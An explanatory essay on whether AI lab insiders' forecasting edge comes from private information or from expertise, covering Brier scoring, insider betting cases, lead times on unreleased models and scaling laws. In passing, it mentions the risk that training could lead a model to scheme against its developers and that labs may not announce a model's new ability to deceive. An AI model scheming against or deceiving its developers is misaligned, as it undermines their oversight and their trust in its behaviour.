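# Private information and forecasting skill among frontier AI lab insiders

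## What counts as an insider, private information and forecasting skill

Frontier labs are the few companies that train the most capable AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Their employees use new models before the public does, see the results of unpublished experiments, and hear what management plans to release and when. Many of them also make predictions about AI, and governments, investors and outside researchers want to know how much to trust those predictions.

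A lab employee could forecast better than an outsider because the employee has seen private information, or because they know more about AI and reason better about it. These two advantages are hard to separate in practice, because labs hire people who already know a lot about AI and then give them access to private information. No published study appears to have scored lab employees and comparable outsiders on the same questions, so the evidence is mostly indirect and is easy to misread unless the terms are clearly defined.

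### One question and three forecasters

Forecasting surveys now include questions like whether a certain lab will release, within six months, a model that scores above 80% on a certain benchmark (a standard set of test problems). The website AI Digest ran a survey on AI progress in 2025, and about half of it concerned performance on benchmarks related to AI research and development, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*.

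An employee of the lab may already know most of the answer, for example that a half-trained version of the model scored 78% last week and that management has tentatively planned a launch four months from now. An academic who studies language models knows neither fact, but does know how the benchmark was built, how many of its official answers are probably wrong (which limits the score any model can reach), and how fast scores on similar tests have risen. A trained generalist may know little about machine learning and will start with how often this lab has released a model in any six-month period, how often companies miss their own dates, and what exactly the question counts as a "release".

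The best-known generalists are the superforecasters, the top 2% of the volunteers whom the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers recruited for a forecasting tournament run by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency. *Asking Better Questions* (2023) reports Tetlock's view that mindset and approach, including a readiness to change one's mind when the facts change, mattered more to success than expertise.

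It is unclear whether the academic or the generalist would do better on the benchmark question. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, of which Tetlock is president, brought together 169 superforecasters and subject experts to forecast risks from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. By mid-2025, 38 of the near-term questions had resolved, and the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate overall. Experts could still have been more accurate on AI, since this result averages over many subjects. The result also doesn't show how someone who had seen the 78% would have done.

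A case similar to the example occurred in December 2025. Over about a week, a handful of accounts on Polymarket, a website where people bet on future events, bet that OpenAI would release a new language model by 13 December. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on the 11th, and four of the accounts together made over $13,000, according to The Information. The bets fed suspicions that some account owners work at the companies they bet on. Perhaps they do, but they may instead have read public rumours well or been lucky, and one correct bet is far too little evidence to tell which.

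### The terms

An *insider* is a person with lawful access to a frontier lab's non-public information, usually an employee or executive. *Private information* means forecast-relevant facts that the insider knows but the public doesn't yet. The 78% counts as private information, but a published paper doesn't, even if few people have read it. *Access* means having private information, regardless of what the person does with it.

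*Expertise* is trained knowledge of a subject, which a person keeps after leaving the company. *Forecasting skill* is the ability to turn given information into accurate, well-calibrated probabilities. This definition is narrower than the one used in meteorology, where any improvement on a simple baseline counts as skill. Insiders require the narrower definition because a person can beat a baseline just by looking at the answer.

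In a 2026 criminal case, US prosecutors charged a Google software engineer over bets on which people would top Google's list of the most-searched names of 2025. They allege that he looked up the figures before publication and made more than $1.2 million. According to the complaint, as reported in the Associated Press's *Google employee charged with using confidential search data to make $1.2 million* (2026), he first bet on the rapper Kendrick Lamar, then placed new bets when the internal data showed the singer D4vd in the lead. The betting market at the time gave D4vd only a slim chance of appearing among the top names, according to CBS News' *Google employee accused of making over $1.2M on Polymarket through insider trading*. If the allegations are right, his advantage came almost entirely from access to the data and required no forecasting skill. His lawyers moved to dismiss the charges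 in September, according to Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026), so this account reflects only the prosecution's side so far.

Some insiders decide the outcome as well as knowing about it. The law firm Seward & Kissel, in *When Content Becomes Confidential*, lists three ways to make money on a prediction market: be better than everyone else at combining public information, be clairvoyant, or control the result. A chief executive who says that a model will launch by June is partly forecasting and partly announcing a decision. The public doesn't know about that decision, so it counts as access to private information, and a correct forecast of this sort is not evidence of skill.

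OpenAI treats what its staff know as something they could trade on. It recently banned employees from using confidential information to bet on prediction markets and then fired a worker who broke the rule, according to Semafor's *Companies largely quiet over insider trading on prediction markets* (2026). Few of the more than 100 companies, law firms, banks and funds that Semafor asked had explicit rules on this.

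The *horizon* of a forecast is the time between making it and the event or date that settles it. The benchmark question has a horizon of at most six months. *Lead time* is how long an insider knows something before outsiders learn it. In the Google case, the alleged trading began in October and the company published its list on 4 December, so the lead time was between one and two months. An insider can have a lead time of three weeks on a question with a horizon of ten years, so one can't be inferred from the other.

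### Scoring a forecast

The standard measure for comparing forecasters' accuracy on yes-or-no questions is the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A lower score is better.

- A 90% forecast of an event that happens scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01.
- A 90% forecast of an event that does not happen scores (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81.

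A forecaster's overall score is the average over many questions. Anyone can get 0.25 by answering 50% every time.

The score comes from weather forecasting. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a measure on which forecasters could not do better by saying something other than what they believed. His original version adds the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so it runs from 0 to 2, double today's usual scale. In his example, it rained on three of ten occasions. The ten forecasts scored 0.19, while a forecaster who could not tell the occasions apart and said 30% every time would have scored 0.42. On the modern scale, those scores are 0.095 and 0.21.

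A little algebra shows why honesty pays, and also where access enters. Let *p* be the probability that a forecaster's information really supports, and *q* the probability that the forecaster states. The expected score is

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

The term (*q* − *p*)² is the penalty for stating something other than what the information supports, and it vanishes when *q* equals *p*. Forecasting skill shrinks it. The remainder, *p*(1 − *p*), is a floor that no amount of skill can lower, because it depends only on how much the information settles. If public evidence supports 60% on a set of questions, the best possible outsider can expect to average 0.24 on them. Suppose private information would move the right answer to 95% on some of those questions and to 5% on the others. The floor then drops to 0.0475. An insider with mediocre judgment, who timidly says 75% and 25% instead,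 still averages 0.0875, far ahead of the flawless outsider. (The fuller statistical treatment, by Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021), in *Bias, Information, Noise*, splits forecasting error into bias, missing information and noise.)

Forecasts are *calibrated* when their stated probabilities match how often things happen, so about 70% of events given a 70% chance occur. Brier tabulated 85 rain forecasts and found a real but distorted relationship between the stated probabilities and how often it rained. When forecasters put the chance of rain at 80% or more, it rained half the time. Calibration alone is not enough for a good score, though. Someone who always quotes the long-run frequency of rain is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone tell which days will be wet. Brier noted that the most useful forecasts are generally those near 0 or 1, and private information lets an insider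 make such forecasts safely.

### Two counterfactual tests

Two thought experiments define how much of an insider's advantage comes from access. The *briefing test* gives a skilled outsider everything the insider has seen and measures how much of the gap in accuracy closes. The *removal test* takes away the insider's access but leaves all their expertise and skill, and measures how much of the advantage remains.

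The figures below are invented average Brier scores for one insider and one outsider over the same questions.

| | Public information only | Public and private information |
|---|---|---|
| Outsider's judgment | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| Insider's judgment | 0.17 | 0.12 |

The observed gap is 0.08 (0.20 against 0.12). Briefing the outsider closes 0.06 of it, or three-quarters. Cutting off the insider's access to private information leaves an advantage of 0.03, a little over a third of the gap. These shares add up to more than the whole because, in the example, private information improves the outsider's score by 0.06 and the insider's by only 0.05, perhaps because the insider's expertise would have let them guess part of it anyway. With highly technical information, the difference could run the other way, since an expert gets more out of a training log than a layman does. The share of the gap due to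 access may therefore have no single value, and anyone who runs only one of the tests should report which one.

The advantage that remains after the removal test is also a mixture of expertise and forecasting skill. Separating the two requires another comparison, for instance with an outside academic who knows the field equally well.

Ordinary life supplies only two cells of the table, the outsider with public information and the insider with private information. The other two need an experiment or a lucky approximation. New hires come close to the briefing test because they are skilled outsiders who suddenly get access. *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, a post by Buck and Anders on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, includes a few informal reports from new hires and their colleagues. Some employees known to Buck and Anders moderately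 changed their views on the risk of misalignment (AI systems pursuing aims their developers did not intend) after seeing how their company trains its models and deals with such problems. Others said the proprietary information did not change their views much. Nobody has scored whether the new opinions were more accurate.

The closest approximation to the removal test is to ask employees about a rival lab. An Anthropic engineer forecasting Google's next model keeps all of their expertise but loses most of their access to private information. As Buck and Anders observe, employees have to wait for news of other companies like everyone else. The approximation is imperfect because some labs are good at tracking rumours about competitors, and because an engineer who has privately seen a training method work at one company has reason to expect that it will work at another.

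### Hard cases

The release dates and test scores known to an employee who left a lab a year ago have mostly become public or irrelevant, so on the benchmark question this person is now in nearly the same position as the academic. Other knowledge lasts longer. Buck and Anders think it is valuable to know how an organisation works internally and how far to trust particular people, which outsiders find hard to assess even though it isn't secret. A workable way to distinguish private information from expertise is to ask whether the person could write it down and hand it over. "The safety team lost that argument in May" is a fact, and it is private information until it becomes public. A trained sense of which experimental results will hold up is expertise. A former employee therefore has plenty of expertise but less and less private information.

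An outside evaluator who tests a model before release under an agreement with the lab meets the definition of an insider, because the evaluator has lawful access to results that are not public. But this access is narrow. The evaluator may know the model's benchmark score better than most of the lab's staff without knowing what the lab is training next.

Well-connected researchers outside the labs are harder to classify. Buck Shlegeris, the post's first author, does not work at a lab but talks to lab researchers all the time. His contacts in AI safety usually tell him only what their employers would approve of, while other researchers occasionally volunteer what look to him like leaks of important secrets. He is not an insider under the definition, because nobody has given him lawful access, but he has some private information, mixed with rumours he cannot check. This matters mostly because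 he uses his own position as the baseline when he estimates that the informational advantage of a lab job is roughly two and a half months of early news. The gap is larger for a member of the public who hears no rumours.

Labs keep some information in compartments, so an employee walled off from the main training run is an insider with little access to information about it. Buck and Anders guess that a technical employee closes more than half of the information gap between a researcher like Shlegeris and the company's chief executive, which still leaves a good part of the gap open. Job titles are a poor guide to access and can suggest either too much or too little. The Google engineer allegedly got his figures from marketing material, through a tool that the company says was available to all employees. At an AI lab, a salesperson might know the launch date but not the score, and an engineer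 the reverse. Access is best judged for each person and question, because knowing that someone works at OpenAI settles it for very few questions.

On some questions nobody has private information, because the answer does not yet exist inside the company. For example, according to Buck and Anders, the public reaction to ChatGPT seems to have surprised even the people who built it, even though they had already seen the model.

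### Why the distinction matters

If the insiders' advantage comes from access to private information, a lab could remove their edge over other competent forecasters by publishing its internal scores and planned dates. A government that wanted better forecasts could also demand those documents and give them to people it already trusts. If the advantage comes from expertise, publishing the documents would change little, and the government would have to consult people who know the field. It could find many of them in universities or among former lab employees.

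How long to keep listening to an insider also depends on whether their forecasts rest on access or expertise. A forecast that rests on access loses its special value once the facts become public, and an insider who was right about three launches in a row has shown no particular ability to forecast ten years ahead. Expertise goes out of date more slowly, and insiders keep it when they leave the lab.

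Disclosure can also be partial. Buck and Anders mention SB-53, a California law that requires companies to report every three months to the state's Office of Emergency Services on risks from the models they use internally. Such a report can narrow the information gap between insiders and the officials who receive it, provided someone in the office can interpret it. It helps other forecasters only if the contents reach them.

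## Knowledge of unreleased models

Staff at frontier labs often work with a new model for weeks or months before anyone else can try it. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a report on the abilities and risks of Claude Mythos Preview, the company gave employees an early version of the model on 24 February 2026 and published its test results on 7 April. Employees therefore had six weeks in which they could check results that outsiders had to guess.

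### What early use teaches

Labs save copies of a model during training and can test them, so an employee with early access sees both the model's benchmark scores and how fast they are rising. Anthropic concluded from early signs during training that Mythos Preview would probably be very capable, so some staff had a good idea of how capable it would be before 24 February. They were worried enough to hold a 24-hour safety review before letting the rest of the company use it, which Anthropic had never done before.

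Employees also see the failures, which companies seldom announce. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that an internal model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether a fluid's speed can grow without limit under the standard equations for fluid flow. Mathematicians had worked on it for about 90 years, and it is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company tried the model on every open Millennium problem and a few others, and about 10,000 AI agents worked at once in the group that found the solution. An outsider could reasonably have read this as a one-off success that required an enormous amount of computing.

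On 6 October OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts, apparently by the same model. They came out of about 4,000 problems and fell into 372 groups of related results. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, and nearly all of them came from a single agent answering a single prompt, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*. Employees who watched the results arrive knew how often the model failed and how cheap its successes had become. Outsiders learned part of this later in September, when OpenAI said the model had resolved more than 100 open problems in under a month of training, as Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* recounts. They got the number of attempts only in October. (Many of the proofs come in a form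 that a computer can check, but nobody outside had verified the whole collection when it appeared.)

### Which forecasts it helps with

Early access helps forecasters most on questions about the next benchmark record. According to Yicai's *OpenAI内部模型88小时暴力攻克千禧年数学难题* (2026), an internal OpenAI model solved close to 48% of a set of unsolved mathematics problems, almost three times the best result of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's strongest public model. Suppose a question in early September 2026 had asked for the best score on that set by the end of the year. An outsider extending the trend from Astra's score of 16% or 17% would have been very unlikely to forecast a figure near 48%. An OpenAI employee could have seen the internal score, and would only have had to forecast whether OpenAI would publish it or release the model in time.

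Access to a model helps less in predicting what it will be able to do next. OpenAI's agents surprised the company's researchers by settling a related question about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity, even though the researchers had access to the model and had given it the problem.

Anthropic's work on the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, is a more ambiguous case. In August 2026 the company reported that an unreleased research version of Claude had tried and failed to prove the hypothesis but had made progress on a related problem. It did not expect the techniques to lead to a proof (*Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities*, 2026). In November the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge claimed to have found a proof with Claude, which mathematicians have yet to work through. The August statement may still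 be right, because it was about one set of techniques. But anyone who took the statement to mean that a proof was years away was probably wrong, even though it came from people who knew the model well.

Early access to a model helps very little in forecasting the wider economy. For example, to predict from a benchmark score whether employment among young programmers will fall by 10% within three years, a forecaster has to predict whether firms will buy the model, what they will use it for, whether they will then hire fewer people, and how the rest of the economy will do in the meantime. An employee who has used the model for a month has not learned much about whether firms will buy it, and has learned almost nothing about the later steps.

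OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence*, published in December 2026, has some data on that first step. It compares GPT-5.6 with GPT-5.5 on GDPval, a benchmark of professional work tasks, and checks whether business customers increased their use of frontier models most in the kinds of work where the new model had improved most. Across 19 departments, such as engineering and marketing, the correlation was 0.34, which means the benchmark gains account for about 12% (0.34 squared) of the variation in usage growth. With only 19 departments, a correlation at least that strong would turn up by chance about 15% of the time if there were no relationship. So an employee who saw the GDPval scores before GPT-5.6 came out in July gained at best a faint idea of which departments would increase their use most, and predicting effects on jobs would take several more steps.

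### How long employees have known

The table gives the dates for four models.

| Model | Inside the lab | Results public | Gap | Open to the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | training ended August 2022 | 14 March 2023 | about 7 months | 14 March 2023 |
| o1 | project existed by November 2023 | September 2024 | about 10 months | September 2024 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | staff use from 24 February 2026 | 7 April 2026 | 6 weeks | no general release |
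| OpenAI's mathematics model | training from 28 August 2026 | 8 September 2026 | 11 days | not by 24 November 2026 |

The gaps are measured from different starting points, so they are only roughly comparable. GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, and was released to the public on 14 March 2023, according to the page *GPT-4* on LifeArchitect.ai, a website that tracks language models. In between, OpenAI spent six months making the model safer and took early feedback from more than 50 outside experts, who therefore shared some of the employees' advance knowledge. An employee who tried GPT-4 in August would have used a rougher version than the one released.

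The o1 date is the least reliable. It comes from a footnote by Buck Shlegeris, not from OpenAI, and it refers to the existence of Q*, the earlier work behind o1. Ten months is therefore the staff's lead on a research direction, and their lead on the finished model may have been much shorter.

The length of insiders' lead on Mythos Preview depends on whether it is measured to the publication of results or to public use. Outsiders could read the scores after six weeks, but only selected partners could use the model. On 9 June, Anthropic released a newer model in two versions. Fable 5 is for general use and blocks work in risky fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5 does not have those blocks and is available only to a small number of trusted partners. By then, Anthropic's staff had been using models of this kind for fifteen weeks.

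The gap between results and use is even wider for OpenAI's mathematics model. The public learned what the model could do eleven days after training began. In October OpenAI was working on releasing it but gave no date, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. It was still unreleased on 24 November, according to Mills (2026) in the Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*.

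Labs have repeatedly published mathematical results before releasing the models that produced them. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) presented attempts at ten research problems in February 2026, and in May OpenAI (2026) announced that a model had disproved a geometry conjecture from 1946. Insiders' lead on this kind of news has since shrunk to days. OpenAI's models produced two more claimed proofs on 16 and 18 October, according to Dir.bg's *OpenAI твърди, че AI модели са решили трудни задачи в математиката*, and the company announced them on Monday 26 October, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI anunță o descoperire surprinzătoare*. Eisenstadt and Metz's *Anthropic researcher claims AI helped solve 150-year-old Riemann hypothesis* reports that Alpöge found his Riemann proof on a Sunday night, messaged Anthropic's chief executive to ask about announcing it, and published it that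 Friday.

These short gaps are probably not typical of everything employees know. Labs choose what to announce, and proving a famous theorem is better publicity than finding that a model has a new ability to deceive. Outsiders cannot date the models and abilities that labs have never mentioned, so any list of known lags leaves out the longest ones.

### The estimate of two and a half months

In spring 2026 Shlegeris estimated the value of inside information by comparing it with seeing future news early. He asked how many months of the AI news and rumours he would otherwise hear later he would have to see now for that to be as attractive as taking a job at a frontier lab and learning what its employees normally learn. His median guess was 2.5 months.

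The comparison measures how useful the information would be for making AI go well. It leaves out other benefits of a lab job, such as using the newest models to speed up one's own research. There is also no obvious way to convert it into a measure of forecasting accuracy. Someone with a 2.5-month crystal ball could correctly answer nearly every public question about AI that settles within ten weeks, including questions about rival labs. An employee could not, but might know of a research result that will stay secret for a year. The crystal ball and the employee's knowledge could be equally useful to a safety researcher but help with quite different forecasts.

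Shlegeris presents the number as a guess. He informally asked some lab employees he knew, and their median view was similar, but he says he would like someone to run a proper survey. The employees had seen the private information, though people who talk regularly to an outside safety researcher may not be typical of lab staff.

He considers three kinds of information and puts the most weight on safety work, meaning how labs train current models to behave, what goes wrong, and what they do about it. His main example is character training, which shapes a model's personality and values. He says frontier labs have published very little about it. He would especially like to know how labs combine safety training with the reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards for success) that makes models more capable, since this could affect whether a model learns to scheme against its developers.

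Model capabilities come second. He cited GPT-4 and o1 as models whose capabilities employees knew about long before outsiders did, but he thought that by 2026 labs were releasing models so soon after testing them that employees no longer learned about capabilities much sooner than he did. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 also surprised most people, including staff at American labs, by being much better than they expected.

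He gives the least weight to algorithms and architecture (a model's internal design). Open-weight models, which anyone can download and study, were not far behind the labs' own models despite being trained with less computing power and worse data. He takes this as a sign that the labs have few important secrets. A few past research secrets, such as the Chinchilla scaling laws, mattered but have since become public.

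Shlegeris already hears a lot from friends at the labs, so a job at one would mainly add that company's commercially sensitive information, and internal compartmentalization would limit how much of it he saw. He also thinks that few things have been common knowledge across the labs but unknown outside them. The value of a job therefore depends a lot on the lab.

The top score on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number, has lately risen by about 15 points a year, so 2.5 months of progress is about 3 points. This conversion treats insiders' whole advantage as early knowledge of capabilities, but Shlegeris gives more weight to knowledge of safety work, which the index doesn't measure.

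### Rumours and leaks

Some inside information reaches competitors and outsiders early, though often garbled. Willison (2026) reports in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* that in August 2026 Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had a breakthrough on a problem about fluids. By 1 September, 17 days later, OpenAI had heard that two Millennium Prize problems had been solved. The pair had actually solved a version of the Euler problem, which is not on the Millennium list. The rumour was still accurate enough to prompt OpenAI to start its own effort, which led to the Navier–Stokes result.

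Outsiders can also find traces of coming models in public software. In the last week of October 2026, users of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, noticed the name "gpt-6.2-astra" in their usage statistics, according to Kiến Thức's *Lộ diện dấu vết hai mô hình AI mới*. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, so anyone who believed the reports had at least two weeks' warning. Several other clues from the same weeks pointed to a Claude Fable 5.5, but the model Anthropic released on 9 November was Fable 5.2. Someone also uploaded fake files that supposedly came from the training of the next Mythos model. Telling good clues from bad ones takes skill, and an employee of the lab in question doesn't need to do it.

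### Objections to the estimate

Several commenters on the post thought it overlooked important things that employees learn. One said that people inside a lab work on an idea years before the lab knows whether it will succeed. Some of these ideas fail, and the lab neglects others that turn out to matter, but the commenter found them a far better guide than public discussion. If this is right, employees know which ideas might work long before outsiders do, though their lead in learning which ones succeed is much shorter. Knowing the candidates could improve forecasts several years out, for which news about the next model is of little use. But many of the candidates are dead ends, and nobody appears to have checked how well they predict what labs later build.

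Another commenter argued that reading a lab's internal documents would teach much less than running one's own experiments there, and compared this to the difference between reinforcement learning from a system's own actions and from a record of another's. An employee can also ask whoever ran an experiment about it. The argument seems right, but it mostly concerns expertise, while the crystal ball only measures the value of being told things early. It does suggest that giving outsiders a lab's documents would close less of the gap than one might hope.

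Working at a lab could also make someone's judgment worse. Employees who are sure that only their company knows how to build some capability may ignore outside research on it, much as established firms have wrongly dismissed start-ups they knew about. The surprise over DeepSeek-V3 is consistent with this, but outsiders were surprised too, so it is weak evidence that lab staff in particular overlooked outside research.

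Commenters also questioned two of the premises. One had the impression that labs have kept many trade secrets from outside researchers, with more knowledge flowing between labs than out to open developers, and couldn't reconcile this with the claim that open-weight models are close behind. Open developers may catch up by distillation (training on the outputs of the leading models), or the secrets may not matter much. Shlegeris notes that distillation makes open developers' algorithms look better than they are. Another commenter agreed that the labs have little secret knowledge, but thought the gap was larger than it looks because open developers concentrate on programming and computer use and their training data contains more of the test questions. If labs have more secrets than Shlegeris thinks, 2.5 months is too low.

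Another exchange suggests the opposite. Someone asked why labs guard character training so closely, and the reply was that they are fairly open about it, since OpenAI writes about the document that sets out how its models should behave, and Anthropic has written about its models' characters and worked on an open implementation. This matters for the estimate because character training is Shlegeris's central example of the most valuable kind of inside information. But publishing the intended character is different from publishing the training method, which he was mostly asking about.

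### What shortens and lengthens the lead

Competition gives a lab a reason to release models quickly, because delay can lose it customers when a rival may soon offer something as good. Shlegeris doubts that OpenAI could hold back a leading model for seven months again, as it did with GPT-4. In November 2026 Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all released new flagship models within ten days, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). OpenAI's own list of releases shows GPT-6 Sol on 22 September and its successor, GPT-6.1 Sol, one week later. With releases this frequent, outsiders rarely have to wait long for something newer to test. Each model may still spend as long inside the company as before, since a lab can develop several at once.

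Rivalry over scientific credit also pushes labs to disclose results quickly. OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes solution three days after the agents found it, while Alpöge and Buckmaster were rushing to release their own work. The advisory panel of mathematicians that OpenAI set up afterwards also urged AI companies to publish mathematical results promptly and to disclose the model, prompts and computing power used to produce them.

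A company far ahead of its rivals would face less of this pressure. Shlegeris expects that a lab could gain such a lead if its AI systems greatly sped up its own research. The lab could then keep its best model for internal use and sell a weaker one, and outsiders testing the public model would underestimate what the lab had. He also expects gossip to become scarce in such a period, when two months of news would contain much more progress than it does now.

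Labs also hold back models that aren't ready. An experimental OpenAI model reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, but OpenAI had still not released it by that November. OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek explained that public releases now need a lot of polish, as quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI promises a “much better version” of its Olympic math gold model*.

Safety concerns can delay a release for longer, or prevent it. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview largely because the model could find and exploit unknown security flaws in major operating systems and web browsers, which would help attackers as well as defenders. GPT-6 Astra needed stronger safeguards before release for a similar reason, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*. Both companies still published a good deal about the models. When a lab withholds a model but publishes its scores, employees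 have little advantage on benchmark questions. They have a larger advantage on questions about how the model behaves in everyday work, because outsiders can't try it.

Mills reported that by November 2026 staff at both companies were debating whether to stop releasing frontier models to the public and use them only internally. More than two dozen sources are cited, and they described the unreleased models as far more powerful than the public ones. Because the sources are anonymous and the article gives no scores, readers can't tell how large the gap is, although OpenAI had already said publicly that its mathematics model was significantly more capable than Astra. An OpenAI spokesperson said new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said the company may hold models back even when doing so costs money, but also that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

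Even when a lab releases a model promptly, outsiders who use it every day may still know much less about it than the lab's staff. Labs increasingly sell finished products, such as research assistants and programming agents, in which users can't see exactly what the underlying model is doing. Shlegeris expects more of this because applications earn higher profits than plain access to a model.

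## Knowledge of internal scaling results

Labs can also forecast how good a model will be before they train it. The largest training runs cost too much to repeat, so a lab first trains a series of small models by the same method, measures how fast they improve with more computing power (*compute*), and extends the trend to the size it wants to build. Labs and universities have published papers on this procedure, but outsiders mostly lack the results for models now in training.

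An employee may know the scaling curve that the lab fitted to its small training runs, which experiments failed, and how much more useful models become further along the curve. Even employees know the last of these only roughly.

### From small runs to a large one

A language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word), and its *loss* measures how badly it predicts text. Lower is better. A *scaling law* is a fitted curve that relates loss to the compute, data or parameters used in training. A common form is

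$$L(C) = E + A\,C^{-\alpha}$$

- *L*(*C*) is the loss of a model trained with compute *C*.
- *E* is the irreducible loss, which remains however much compute the lab spends, because nobody can predict text perfectly.
- *A* sets the size of the reducible loss, the part that more compute can remove.
- *α*, the exponent, sets how fast the reducible loss shrinks as compute grows.

Suppose a lab trains three models with 1, 10 and 100 units of compute and measures losses of 2.500, 2.391 and 2.294. The first tenfold increase lowered the loss by 0.109 and the second by 0.097, or 89% as much. Under the formula, each tenfold increase multiplies the reducible loss by 10^(−*α*), so *α* is about 0.05. *A* is then about 1 and *E* about 1.5, and the curve predicts a loss of 2.00 for a run of a million units. The lab can check the forecast by training that model.

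If the third model's loss had instead been 2.291 by chance, the same arithmetic would give an exponent of 0.037 and a predicted loss of 1.97. An error of 0.003 in a small run would therefore cause an error of about 0.03 in the forecast. This is a good reason to fit many runs rather than three, and to use the same training method for all of them.

The best-known example is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI fitted a curve of this form to models that used no more than one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It measured loss on its own internal code, which it had kept out of the training data. Shortly after the main run began, OpenAI used the curve to predict GPT-4's final loss without looking at partial results, and the prediction was very accurate. Employees could therefore know the expected loss even before the model was finished, which was about seven months before its release.

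OpenAI also predicted how often GPT-4 would solve problems from HumanEval, a set of Python programming exercises, using models with at most one thousandth of its compute. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The predictions were good for most groups, but GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group. Methods like this work only if small models sometimes solve a problem, since otherwise there is no success rate to extrapolate. This is a serious limitation because people often most want forecasts of abilities that small models don't have.

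OpenAI gave the Hindsight Neglect task as an example of an ability that remains hard to predict. The task tests whether a model can judge a bet by its odds rather than its outcome. Earlier models had done worse on it as they got larger, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

The GPT-4 Technical Report did not disclose the model's size, training compute, data or training method. Its scaling graphs show compute as a fraction of GPT-4's. A reader could roughly estimate the scaling exponent from them, because it doesn't depend on the unit of compute, but couldn't work out how much compute any point represented.

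### What the exponent is worth

Suppose outsiders know only that *α* lies between 0.04 and 0.06, while an employee knows it is 0.05. The table shows the share of today's reducible loss that would remain after an increase in compute.

| Increase in compute | *α* = 0.04 | *α* = 0.05 | *α* = 0.06 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 91% | 89% | 87% |
| 100 times | 83% | 79% | 76% |
| 1,000 times | 76% | 71% | 66% |

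For a run with ten times the compute, the outsiders' range is only 4 percentage points wide, so knowing the exponent gives the employee little advantage. At a thousand times the compute, the range is 10 points wide.

The uncertainty looks larger in forecasts of when something will happen. Removing a fifth of the reducible loss takes about 41 times the compute if *α* is 0.06 and about 265 times if it is 0.04. If a lab's largest run grew tenfold every two years, it would reach that much compute in a little over three years in the first case and nearly five in the second.

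All of this assumes that the training method stays the same, which is doubtful over several years. In April 2026, Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* reported that a new method needed less than a tenth of the compute of the company's previous model, Llama 4 Maverick, to reach the same capabilities. Meta had checked this by fitting a scaling law to a series of small models. That reduction has about the same effect as a tenfold larger run, and someone who knew only the old curve would have missed it. An employee's exponent is therefore most likely to be out of date for distant forecasts, which are also where it is most valuable.

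Outsiders can predict some of a lab's scaling results from published scaling laws. *GPT-4 Predictions*, a blog post written before GPT-4 came out, used public scaling laws to forecast the model's loss and benchmark scores. It assumed that benchmark scores rise linearly as loss falls and that OpenAI had made no major algorithmic advance. A follow-up by the same author, *Retrospective on ‘GPT-4 Predictions’ After the Release of GPT-4*, judged the forecasts of the loss and of some capabilities fairly accurate. This is weak evidence, because OpenAI had published no comparable loss figure and the retrospective had to infer one from GPT-4's benchmark score. Still, it suggests that someone without access to internal results could have predicted a good part of what OpenAI's staff knew.

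### Scaling reinforcement learning

Labs now spend much more compute on reinforcement learning after the initial training on text (*pretraining*), and until recently there was little public research on how its results scale. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip) to study it. They fitted an S-shaped curve:

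$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{R_{\max} - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

Here *R* is the share of problems the model solves, *R*₀ is its starting value and *R*max is its ceiling. *C*mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and *B* sets how steeply the curve rises.

The curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run on an 8-billion-parameter model closely predicted the results up to 100,000. For a larger model, the extrapolation went from 16,000 GPU-hours to 45,000. These predictions covered a two- to threefold increase in compute, compared with 10,000-fold for the prediction of GPT-4's loss. Interconnects' *How to scale RL* notes that such fits predict the last part of a run from its earlier part, and describes them as very far from the scaling laws for pretraining.

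The choice of curve matters even over short stretches. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) took the first 200 steps of two training runs and fitted each with both an S-shaped curve and a curve that rises steadily with the logarithm of compute. Both curves fitted almost perfectly and were often nearly indistinguishable. They then extended the runs to 350 steps, which nearly doubled the compute. The model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the steady rise, while the one trained on mathematics and some programming levelled off. The predictions were reliable for mathematics but much less so for programming and planning.

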